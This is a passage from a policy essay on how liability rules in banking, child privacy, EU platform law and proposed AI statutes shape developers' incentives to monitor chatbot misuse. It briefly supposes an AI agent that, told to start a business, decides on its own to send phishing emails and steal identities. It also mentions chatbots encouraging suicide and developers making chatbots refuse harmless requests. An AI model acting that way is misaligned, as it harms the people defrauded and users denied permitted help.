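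The reforms FinCEN proposed in April 2026 had still not taken effect by late October. Under the Federal Reserve's version, which resembles the other agencies' versions, supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures and pay less attention to isolated ones. By Takáts's reasoning, this should improve banks' reports, because a bank with a sound program would have less to fear from missing a single transaction. In November FinCEN also proposed changes to banks' checks on their customers. The FDIC (2026), another bank regulator, welcomed the greater flexibility to focus on the most serious threats.

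### Why a website might not ask a child's age

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires some online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Services directed to children must comply whether or not they know a particular user's age. A general-audience service must comply only if it has actual knowledge that a user is a child.

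The rule for general-audience services gives them a reason not to ask users' ages. In 2014 Yelp, the review site, paid $450,000 to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA. Yelp's app had asked new users for their dates of birth, and several thousand gave answers that put them under 14, many of them young enough for COPPA to apply. Yelp let them register anyway. If it had never asked, the FTC would have had a much weaker case. The FTC has also advised general-audience services that they may acquire actual knowledge if they monitor posts and a child mentions her age in one. A chatbot provider that reviews conversations could learn users' ages in the same way.

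Many services just ask users to type in their age, and children can easily lie. A service that used a better method, such as estimating age from a photograph of the user's face, might break COPPA by collecting a child's photograph before it had her parent's consent.

The FTC addressed this problem in 2026. In the FTC's *COPPA* policy statement, the commission promised not to take action against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect personal information from children solely to determine their age. (A mixed-audience service is partly directed to children, but they are not its main audience.) The two commissioners who voted both supported the statement, according to the FTC. A service must meet these conditions:

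- It uses the information only to check age and deletes it promptly afterward.
- It shares the information only with companies that it has taken reasonable steps to vet, and that promise in writing to protect and delete it.
- It explains the collection clearly in its privacy policy and keeps the information secure.
- It takes reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be reasonably accurate.
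- It complies with COPPA in every other respect.

This protects a service for checking users' ages, but not for failing to act on the results. According to a footnote in the statement, a service has actual knowledge that a user is a child if an age check identifies the user as 11. It must then get a parent's consent or stop collecting the child's information. One specialist quoted in *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*, a report by the privacy association IAPP, said that this puts companies "in a bind", because age checks fit the FTC's policy but expose any company with a weak COPPA program to more risk.

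She is right about the incentive, though the law is meant to create some of that exposure. A service that learns it has an 11-year-old user should not be able to treat the child as an adult. The statement's larger weakness is that a service can still avoid all these burdens by never checking. It removes one penalty for checking ages but adds none for failing to check, so it will probably matter most to services that state laws already require to check or that want to for other reasons.

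The promise is also fairly weak. It gives companies no legal rights, and the FTC can withdraw it. It does not bind state attorneys general, who can also enforce COPPA. The FTC plans to review the underlying rule, which could make the protection more durable.

### How the Digital Services Act treats a host that looks

Companies in the European Union faced a problem much like Prodigy's. A directive from 2000 exempted them from liability for material they hosted for users until they knew it was illegal. The EU's highest court later ruled that a host could lose this exemption by playing an "active role", and companies worried that moderation might count as one.

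The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, keeps the exemption and answers that worry:

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 6 | A host is exempt until it knows of illegal content, or, for damages claims, of facts that make the illegality apparent. It keeps the exemption if it then acts quickly to remove the content. |
| 7 | A provider does not lose the exemption solely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care. |
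| 8 | Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor what users store or send. |
| 34 and 35 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create for society and take reasonable steps to reduce them. |

Article 7 is a good-Samaritan rule, but much narrower than Section 230, which also protects a forum that leaves up a libel it has found. A European host that finds illegal content through a voluntary search then knows about it and has to act under Article 6. The FTC's statement similarly protects companies that look, but not if they ignore what they find.

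Articles 6 to 8 therefore resemble the rule in the worked example that bases liability on knowledge but excuses a provider that takes reasonable steps. It is still cheaper for a small host not to look, and Article 8 prevents governments from changing that by imposing a general duty to monitor.

The duties in Articles 34 and 35 partly fill the gap for the largest services. They depend on a service's size, so a service cannot escape them by avoiding knowledge of particular posts. It must assess its risks at least once a year and pay for an independent audit, and it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. A platform could meet much of this duty by using statistics to estimate how much fraud it carries and to test whether its safeguards work. The earlier comparison of three AI providers showed that this kind of monitoring is the safest for a company, but it doesn't identify the person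 defrauding the pensioner.

### YouTube and Cyando

In June 2021, before the new act, the EU's highest court decided two German cases in one judgment. Frank Peterson, a music producer, had sued YouTube and Google because users had posted recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman. The publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran the file-storage service Uploaded, over pirated medical textbooks. The court had to decide when a platform knows enough to lose the hosting exemption, and when it infringes copyright itself by making users' uploads available to the public.

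The court held that a platform's knowledge removes the exemption only when it concerns specific illegal material. General awareness that some users post pirated works is not enough, as the New York court also decided in *Viacom v. YouTube*. The European judges added that YouTube's use of software to detect infringing videos did not mean that it played an active role and knew what the videos contained. This protected the use of detection tools before Article 7 existed. Article 6 repeats the old exemption almost word for word, so the ruling still helps to interpret it.

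The court treated general knowledge differently when deciding whether a platform infringes copyright itself. A platform could infringe if it knew, or should have known, that its users were generally sharing pirated works and it had not adopted the technical measures that a reasonably diligent operator would use. Under that test, a platform gained nothing by avoiding knowledge of individual files, and a detection tool helped its defense. The US Supreme Court had taken a different approach in *Grokster*, counting a failure to filter only alongside other evidence of bad intent.

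The European approach avoids much of the penalty for monitoring because general knowledge of misuse is enough to require a general precaution, such as a filter, and specific knowledge is needed only where the law requires a specific response, such as deleting a file. The copyright part of the ruling now matters less to YouTube, because a 2019 directive requires large content-sharing services to make their best efforts to block works that owners have identified. But courts and lawmakers could apply the distinction between general and specific knowledge to other kinds of misuse.

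### Do the hosting rules cover chatbots?

The hosting exemption probably doesn't cover a chatbot's answers. Feng points out in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, a study of German and EU law, that a host stores information a user has provided, at the user's request. The model produces the answer, so the user has not provided it. A photograph a user uploads, or a conversation a user publishes through a link, fits the definition better. The exemption could therefore cover only part of a conversation.

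A provider outside the exemption also can't rely on Article 7's protection when it searches its answers for misuse, and Article 8 would not stop a government from requiring it to monitor them. It may also escape some duties, such as Article 18's requirement that a host promptly tell the police if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life. Whether that duty would apply to an account like Van Rootselaar's depends partly on whether the provider counts as a host of what its users type.

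The systemic-risk duties also cover very large search engines, so they could apply to chatbots that search the web. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold of 45 million.

National law fills much of the gap, and Feng would base liability under it on knowledge. Feng cites a German ruling about Google's autocomplete feature, which had suggested damaging words alongside people's names. The court treated Google as directly responsible for the suggestions, but required it to act only after it had learned of a violation. Feng would similarly require chatbot providers to respond to notices from rights-holders or trusted outsiders, and to look for violations themselves only in riskier applications. Developers that supply models to other businesses, or publish them openly, would not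 have to look for specific violations or filter outputs.

This would work reasonably well for the copyright and reputation cases that Feng considers. If a chatbot keeps calling a businessman a criminal, he can find out by asking it about himself, and then complain. The same approach would do little for the pensioner, who could not send a notice until she had lost her money. Exempting the original developer would also leave detection to the company that runs the app, which may be much smaller and have fewer investigators.

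The Munich court that barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI summaries took a stricter view, treating the summaries as Google's own content. On that view, there is less reason to wait for a complaint before holding Google responsible. The EU has also extended its product-liability rules, which do not depend on what a company knew, to software. Feng notes that these rules cover death, injury and damage to property or data, but not reputation or copyright. They would not cover the pensioner's lost savings either.

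### Who looks, and who pays for mistakes

| | US banks | Children's ages in the US | EU platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must look | Every bank | No general-audience service, under federal law | The largest services must study their risks, but no host has to check everything |
| What triggers action | Reason to suspect a crime | Actual knowledge that a user is under 13 | Knowledge of specific illegal content |
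| Whom the law protects | Banks that report customers | Services that collect data to check age | Hosts that search voluntarily |
| Main cost to privacy | Secret reports about customers | Checks on adults as well as children | Automated scanning of users' posts |

Of these designs, only the bank rules leave an ordinary company worse off if it doesn't look than if it does. They would be hard to copy for chatbots. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no Fourth Amendment right in their bank records, but a law ordering providers to search private conversations for the police would face the objection described earlier for child abuse images. Conversations also reveal far more than most payments do.

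The harm to privacy depends heavily on what happens to the information afterward. Banks must keep their reports for five years, and 464 agencies can search FinCEN's database. The FTC requires services to delete age-check data promptly, which limits the harm, but a service may have to check every adult to find the children.

Mistakes are easier to correct under the European rules than under the bank rules. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must generally tell the user why, and larger platforms must let users appeal. A bank customer usually never learns of a report and could not sue over it. Secrecy makes sense when a warning would let a launderer move his money, but it also keeps the people best placed to spot an error from pointing it out. An AI provider that secretly reported a novelist to the police would create the same problem, because the novelist might not learn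 of the report until the police made contact.

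## Proposed standards for AI developers: reasonable care, strict liability and conditional protection

Few proposals for AI developers copy the bank rules. Scholars have mainly argued about what a victim should have to prove in court, while lawmakers have considered shielding developers from lawsuits or making them publish their safety plans. Few of these proposals focus on usage monitoring, but each would change what a developer gains or loses by monitoring.

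### Reasonable care

Under a reasonable-care standard, a developer is liable for misuse that sensible monitoring would have caught in time, even if it didn't know about the misuse. A developer that monitored would also have evidence of its care if it missed something.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends this standard. He writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that already clearly applies to AI developers. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue.) One of his examples comes close to a duty to monitor. A user kills himself with information from a chatbot, and the developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. Ramakrishnan thinks courts might set a high bar for such claims but should not rule them out.

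A court would first have to decide that the developer had a duty to look for misuse, and courts have often declined to make sellers investigate their customers. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, which Ramakrishnan quotes, mentions rulings that car dealers don't have to check whether buyers have driver's licenses. The comparison is weaker for a hosted chatbot because the provider serves its customer again with every request, while a dealer no longer sees the car after the sale. But a judge worried about a surge in lawsuits could still rely on the comparison.

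Another obstacle for the pensioner in the earlier fraud example is that negligence law mostly protects people against physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. The victims at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State clearly suffered harm of the kind it covers, but someone who lost only her savings may have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty of care by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. His main example is a company's AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. A user who deliberately commits fraud with a chatbot is a harder case, so the pensioner might need a further extension.

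Critics object that nobody can say in advance what reasonable care requires. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards for AI, in whatever order cases arrived. He worries that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by far more than a month.

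Industry practice can help set the standard. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra penalties when a developer causes a catastrophe after omitting a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, if that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. Under such a rule, Anthropic's 30-day retention policy, while in force, could have become a benchmark for OpenAI. A leading developer's monitoring would then raise expectations for the whole industry, but competitors would also have a reason to prefer that nobody adopt an expensive precaution first.

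Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, thinks a negligence standard would require too little of AI developers. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, he expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques. He compares this to car accident cases, where courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. If he is right, a developer with the usual misuse detector would gain little in court from building a better one.

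Ramakrishnan replies that courts can look more broadly. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. The ruling shows that a decision to release a product can be negligent, but it is weaker evidence that a court would require a company with an ordinary detector to build an exceptional one.

### When internal findings become evidence

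Under a reasonable care standard, a company still takes a legal risk when it studies its product's dangers. It can cite the research as proof of diligence, but Ramakrishnan points out that the research also creates evidence that the product caused harm and that the company knew of the danger. Evidence of that knowledge can lead to punitive damages. He thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can make the manufacturers of those products investigate and disclose risks.

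He proposes two changes that would help. The first is a malfunction rule, under which a plaintiff could reach the jury by showing that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide. She would need fewer of the company's internal documents, so the company would gain less by not having any. The rule would do less for victims of deliberate misuse. If a swindler tricks a chatbot into writing a letter that looks like ordinary business correspondence, the letter is poor evidence that the developer was careless.

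The second is an extra penalty for ignorance. If a developer lost a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harmful incident, it would owe more than the victim's losses. This is the article's most direct response to the incentive not to look. A provider that monitored carefully but missed the swindler would pay ordinary damages at most, while one that never looked would also pay the penalty. Legislatures could add a similar penalty for developers that did not hire independent investigators.

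Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough, because any liability for harm gives a company some reason to avoid finding out what harm it has caused. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate risks in advance, supervised by officials or independent experts.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer saves money by preventing harm and improving its detector, as in the first section's worked example. It still saves money by doing more than the rest of the industry, which might not be true under reasonable care.

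Weil's main argument is that liability gives developers a reason to protect third parties as well as their customers. A customer harmed by a chatbot can put pressure on its developer by switching to a competitor, but a stranger harmed by someone else's use of it cannot. Weil adds that liability works even when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, because courts award damages only for injuries that have happened, whereas a regulator has to settle that question before writing a rule.

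The bill Weil helped to design is much narrower than this argument. Rhode Island's SB 358 would make developers liable when an AI system commits a wrong that no user intended or could reasonably have foreseen. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to send phishing emails and steal people's identities. The developer would be liable because the user was innocent. If the user had asked for the phishing emails, the bill would not apply, so it would not help the pensioner. The bill might also make logs useful to developers, who could defeat a claim with a record of a guilty user's instructions.

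Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability for deliberate misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. Few people would say that the developer should pay merely because its model taught him, and Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would. A swindler who uses a model is likewise responsible for his own crime, but the law often holds more than one party responsible, and a swindler who has spent the money cannot compensate his victims. The case for making the developer pay is stronger when it could have stopped him cheaply.

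His larger objection is that a developer would pay for all the harm a model causes others while collecting only part of its benefits. Suppose people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Most have good reasons, but a few intend to harm themselves. A developer that pays for every overdose but earns almost nothing from each useful answer may make its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject.

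Shavell and Weil have suggested using subsidies to reward public benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect whether a chatbot answers medical questions, because the developer would receive it either way. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would help, and it would be very hard to administer. He is right, but a developer that can recognize the few users in danger can answer the others instead of refusing everyone. Strict liability therefore makes monitoring more valuable as well as making refusal more tempting. With monitoring, the public would keep more useful answers but lose some privacy.

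Some scholars would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. This would avoid the programming-tutor problem, but it leaves open which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself probably qualifies. Finding flaws in complicated software is harder to classify, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. Courts have also generally refused to apply this kind of liability to sellers of dangerous items such as guns, as opposed to their users.

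### A company that cannot pay

Neither standard works well when the harm exceeds everything the developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets that faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. The first three columns below use his figures, and the others follow from them.

| Safety program | Its cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
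|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m |

The comprehensive program is by far the best for society. But the company can lose only its $5 billion, so under strict liability the basic program is cheapest for it. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better because a company can avoid liability altogether by taking care. This is true of the advanced program. If courts accept it as reasonable, the company pays only the program's $50 million cost, which is less than $60 million.

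His figures do not support the same conclusion about the comprehensive program. Meeting that standard would cost the company $200 million, while choosing the basic program and risking bankruptcy would cost only $60 million on average. If a court required the comprehensive program, which is the best one, the company would therefore choose the basic program, which is the worst. Negligence improves on strict liability here only if the standard is affordable compared with what the company has to lose.

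Ramakrishnan also suggests making directors and officers personally liable if a catastrophe occurs and they had not hired independent investigators. Personal liability could matter more to them than billions of dollars in additional damages that the company could never pay.

Insolvency matters less for most of the misuse that monitoring detects. OpenAI could pay a defrauded pensioner, but a start-up with $2 million in the bank might not be able to pay 50. A rule that relies on damages alone would therefore give some of the least supervised companies the weakest incentive to monitor for misuse.

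### Protection for certified developers

Ball would replace lawsuits over user misuse with certification. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members every year. In return, members would be immune from tort claims for harm that users caused by misusing their models. A member would lose this protection if it broke the body's rules or behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

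Ball compares AI to electricity and telephone networks. If someone uses a telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He argues that intelligence is useful for almost everything people do, so making its supplier pay for all misuse would be like charging it for the failings of civilization. The comparison is reasonable for a general tool, but AI can also write the fraudulent messages, which a telephone company doesn't do.

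Victims would lose a good deal under this arrangement. Ball's outline has no compensation fund, so the pensioner would recover nothing from a certified developer that had been merely careless. Ball notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% in a federal program for people injured by vaccines, but that is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund. He also considers weaker versions of the protection, such as removing it when property damage exceeds $500 million, or letting victims sue if they can overcome a presumption that the developer took reasonable care.

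Certification could require monitoring. Ball lists usage monitoring among the safeguards that AI governance should encourage, though he leaves the private bodies to set the standards. Such a body could require misuse detectors, trained reviewers and deadlines for responding to alerts. Its auditors could open test accounts, simulate a fraud and check whether the developer detected it.

If certification did not require monitoring, the exception for recklessness would again give developers some reason not to monitor. A developer that read a user's plan for fraud and kept serving him might lose its immunity, but it would probably keep that immunity if it had never looked.

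Developers might also prefer whichever body demanded the least. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a lax body's license, which would strip protection from every company that body had certified. Careful developers would then avoid certifiers that also certified careless ones. This threat should work for visible disasters, but the commission might never hear about thousands of small frauds that nobody had looked for. Legislators who wanted monitoring could write it into the statute, though this would remove some of the flexibility Ball wants. If they also required reports to the police, they would face the Fourth Amendment problem described earlier.

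A developer that already expected to win most misuse cases would have little reason to accept yearly audits. Justice Sotomayor made a similar point about the copyright safe harbor. In 2016 Matthew Scherer, whom Ramakrishnan cites, proposed creating a stronger incentive by making strict liability the usual rule for AI that a government agency had not certified as safe.

### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill, SB 3444 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*), offered protection on easier terms. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model's risks.

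A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would therefore not have affected the lawsuits over either shooting, and it does not apply to ordinary fraud.

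The safety protocol would have to describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm and respond to it, but only if the developer itself runs the model. The bill sets no standard for the quality of this monitoring. It also requires the developer to have "adhered to that safety and security protocol prior to the release" of the model. Most usage monitoring happens after release, so a developer could argue that it kept its immunity even if it later neglected the monitoring it had promised. A court might find serious neglect reckless, but recklessness depends on awareness of a risk, and a developer that had stopped monitoring would be aware of fewer risks.

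PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported the bill, which critics called unusually permissive. The bill stalled in the Senate, which sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, the date of the bill's last committee deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

### Federal shields and a Florida proposal

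In March 2026 the White House published a blueprint for federal AI legislation. According to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, the blueprint would bar states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful use of their products, but states could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety. The blueprint does not itself change the law (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026).

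Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* likens the proposed limit on penalties to the federal law that protects gun manufacturers. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* contrasts it with Section 230. The limit could apply even when a chatbot wrote the harmful text, a case Section 230 may not cover.

The shield's effect depends largely on whether "penalizing" includes ordinary damages. If it does, the shield would remove the legal risk of finding misuse, but also most of the legal reason to look for it or stop it. A condition could preserve some of that reason, for example by denying the shield to a developer that found a crime in progress and kept helping. But such a condition alone would again favor developers that found nothing.

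Congress has considered several other approaches:

- A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
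- The White House negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn over a package that would combine limits on state AI laws with protections for children online, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, which would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
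- A House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A federal duty of care could reward monitoring, but only if it also protected people who don't use the product. Ramakrishnan cites an earlier federal bill under which developers would have to prevent foreseeable harm "to users". The pensioner never used the chatbot, so a duty limited to users would not cover her.

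Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, took the opposite approach from the White House in September 2026, when he proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The effect on monitoring would depend on the state of mind the law required. If prosecutors had to show that someone at the company knew of the crime, the threat of prosecution would give companies another reason not to monitor. If the chatbot's conduct were enough, companies would have a strong reason to monitor, but also to refuse many harmless requests. A defense for companies with good monitoring would reduce both problems.

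### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

Three states have passed laws that regulate the most advanced models without depending on lawsuits by victims. The California and New York dates and deadlines below come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the financial-technology news site The Paypers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
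| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency enforce it, and victims cannot sue under it (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). Developers must also send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally (Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The law's definitions and structure closely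 follow those of the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

A duty to report incidents partly recreates the problem of knowledge-based liability, as the duty to report child abuse images does. A report could also help victims who sue under ordinary negligence law, even though these statutes give them no new claim. The incentive not to monitor is weakened because the laws mainly concern catastrophes, and a developer could hardly expect a large cyberattack or an escaped model to go unnoticed. But smaller warning signs are easier to miss, and monitoring is largely meant to find them early.

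Frameworks and audits can counteract this incentive. A developer that promises in its framework to monitor for certain kinds of misuse risks enforcement if it doesn't. An auditor can ask how the developer would detect an incident, even if it has never reported one. But if auditors judge a developer only against its own framework, it could pass easily by promising very little.

The three laws may not last in their current form. Just Security identifies liability for catastrophic harm and state reporting duties for frontier developers as main targets of the White House's effort to override state AI laws.

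### Privacy, small developers and open weights

Strict liability would put the most pressure on privacy. A developer would pay for each harm it failed to prevent but usually nothing for reading an innocent person's conversation. It would also pay for misuse inside the zero-retention systems that banks asked for, so it might charge those customers more or make them agree to cover its losses. A court applying a reasonable-care standard can weigh the loss of privacy against the benefits of monitoring and decide that a developer was right not to read everything. Certifiers could go further by limiting how long developers keep conversations and who may open them.

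Small developers would struggle with any rule that required a round-the-clock team of reviewers. The Illinois law avoids this problem through its revenue threshold, and Ball's system avoids it by making membership voluntary. An uncertified developer would still face lawsuits from which its certified competitors were protected, however. Shared detection services could reduce the cost of monitoring, but they would give another company access to private conversations.

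Liability for developers that publish their models' weights need not be strict in practice. Ball argues that it would be under any liability regime, because a company that keeps its weights private can always take more precautions. But a court can ask whether publishing the weights was reasonable given the benefits, and Ramakrishnan thinks it sometimes would be, for instance when attackers already have similar tools and defenders need better ones.

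He also warns that liability can encourage developers to publish model weights because the resulting harm is harder to trace. An attacker's use of a hosted model leaves logs that victims can use to trace the harm, while an attack with downloaded weights may leave none. He considers this incentive worse under strict liability, because under negligence a court could fault the developer for choosing the riskier kind of release. This advantage of negligence is limited, since a victim who can't show which model the attacker used will often lose under either rule.

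The table compares these rules with the knowledge and intent rules that courts apply now. The scores for reasonable care assume that courts ask whether the developer should have looked for misuse. If courts judged only how the developer responded to misuse it had found, the scores would be the same as those for specific knowledge.

| Rule | Does it penalize looking? | Does it reward looking? | Does it require action on what is found? | Privacy | Small or open-weight developers |
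|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific knowledge | Yes | No | Yes | Little pressure to read conversations | Light burden |
| Intent only | Hardly | No | No | Little pressure | Light burden |
| Reasonable care | Somewhat, because findings become evidence | Yes | Yes | Courts can weigh it | Monitoring is costly for small hosts; publishing weights may be negligent |
| Strict liability | Slightly, through punitive damages and proof of causation | Yes, including for better detectors | No, but inaction is expensive | Strongest pressure to read | Small firms may be unable to pay; harm from published weights is hard to trace |
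| Ball's certification, with monitoring required | Slightly | Yes, if lawsuits are a real threat | Yes, if the standard says so | Certifiers can set limits | Voluntary; open weights would need separate standards |
| Ball's certification, without monitoring | Somewhat, through the recklessness exception | No | Only to avoid recklessness | Little pressure | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Somewhat, for the same reason | Barely | Only a published plan | Little pressure | No monitoring plan for models the developer does not run |
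| White House shield, if it covers damages | No | No | No | Little pressure | Protects both |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Slightly, because known incidents must be reported | Somewhat, through frameworks and Illinois's audits | Yes, a report of serious incidents | Little effect on ordinary conversations | Main duties fall on large developers |
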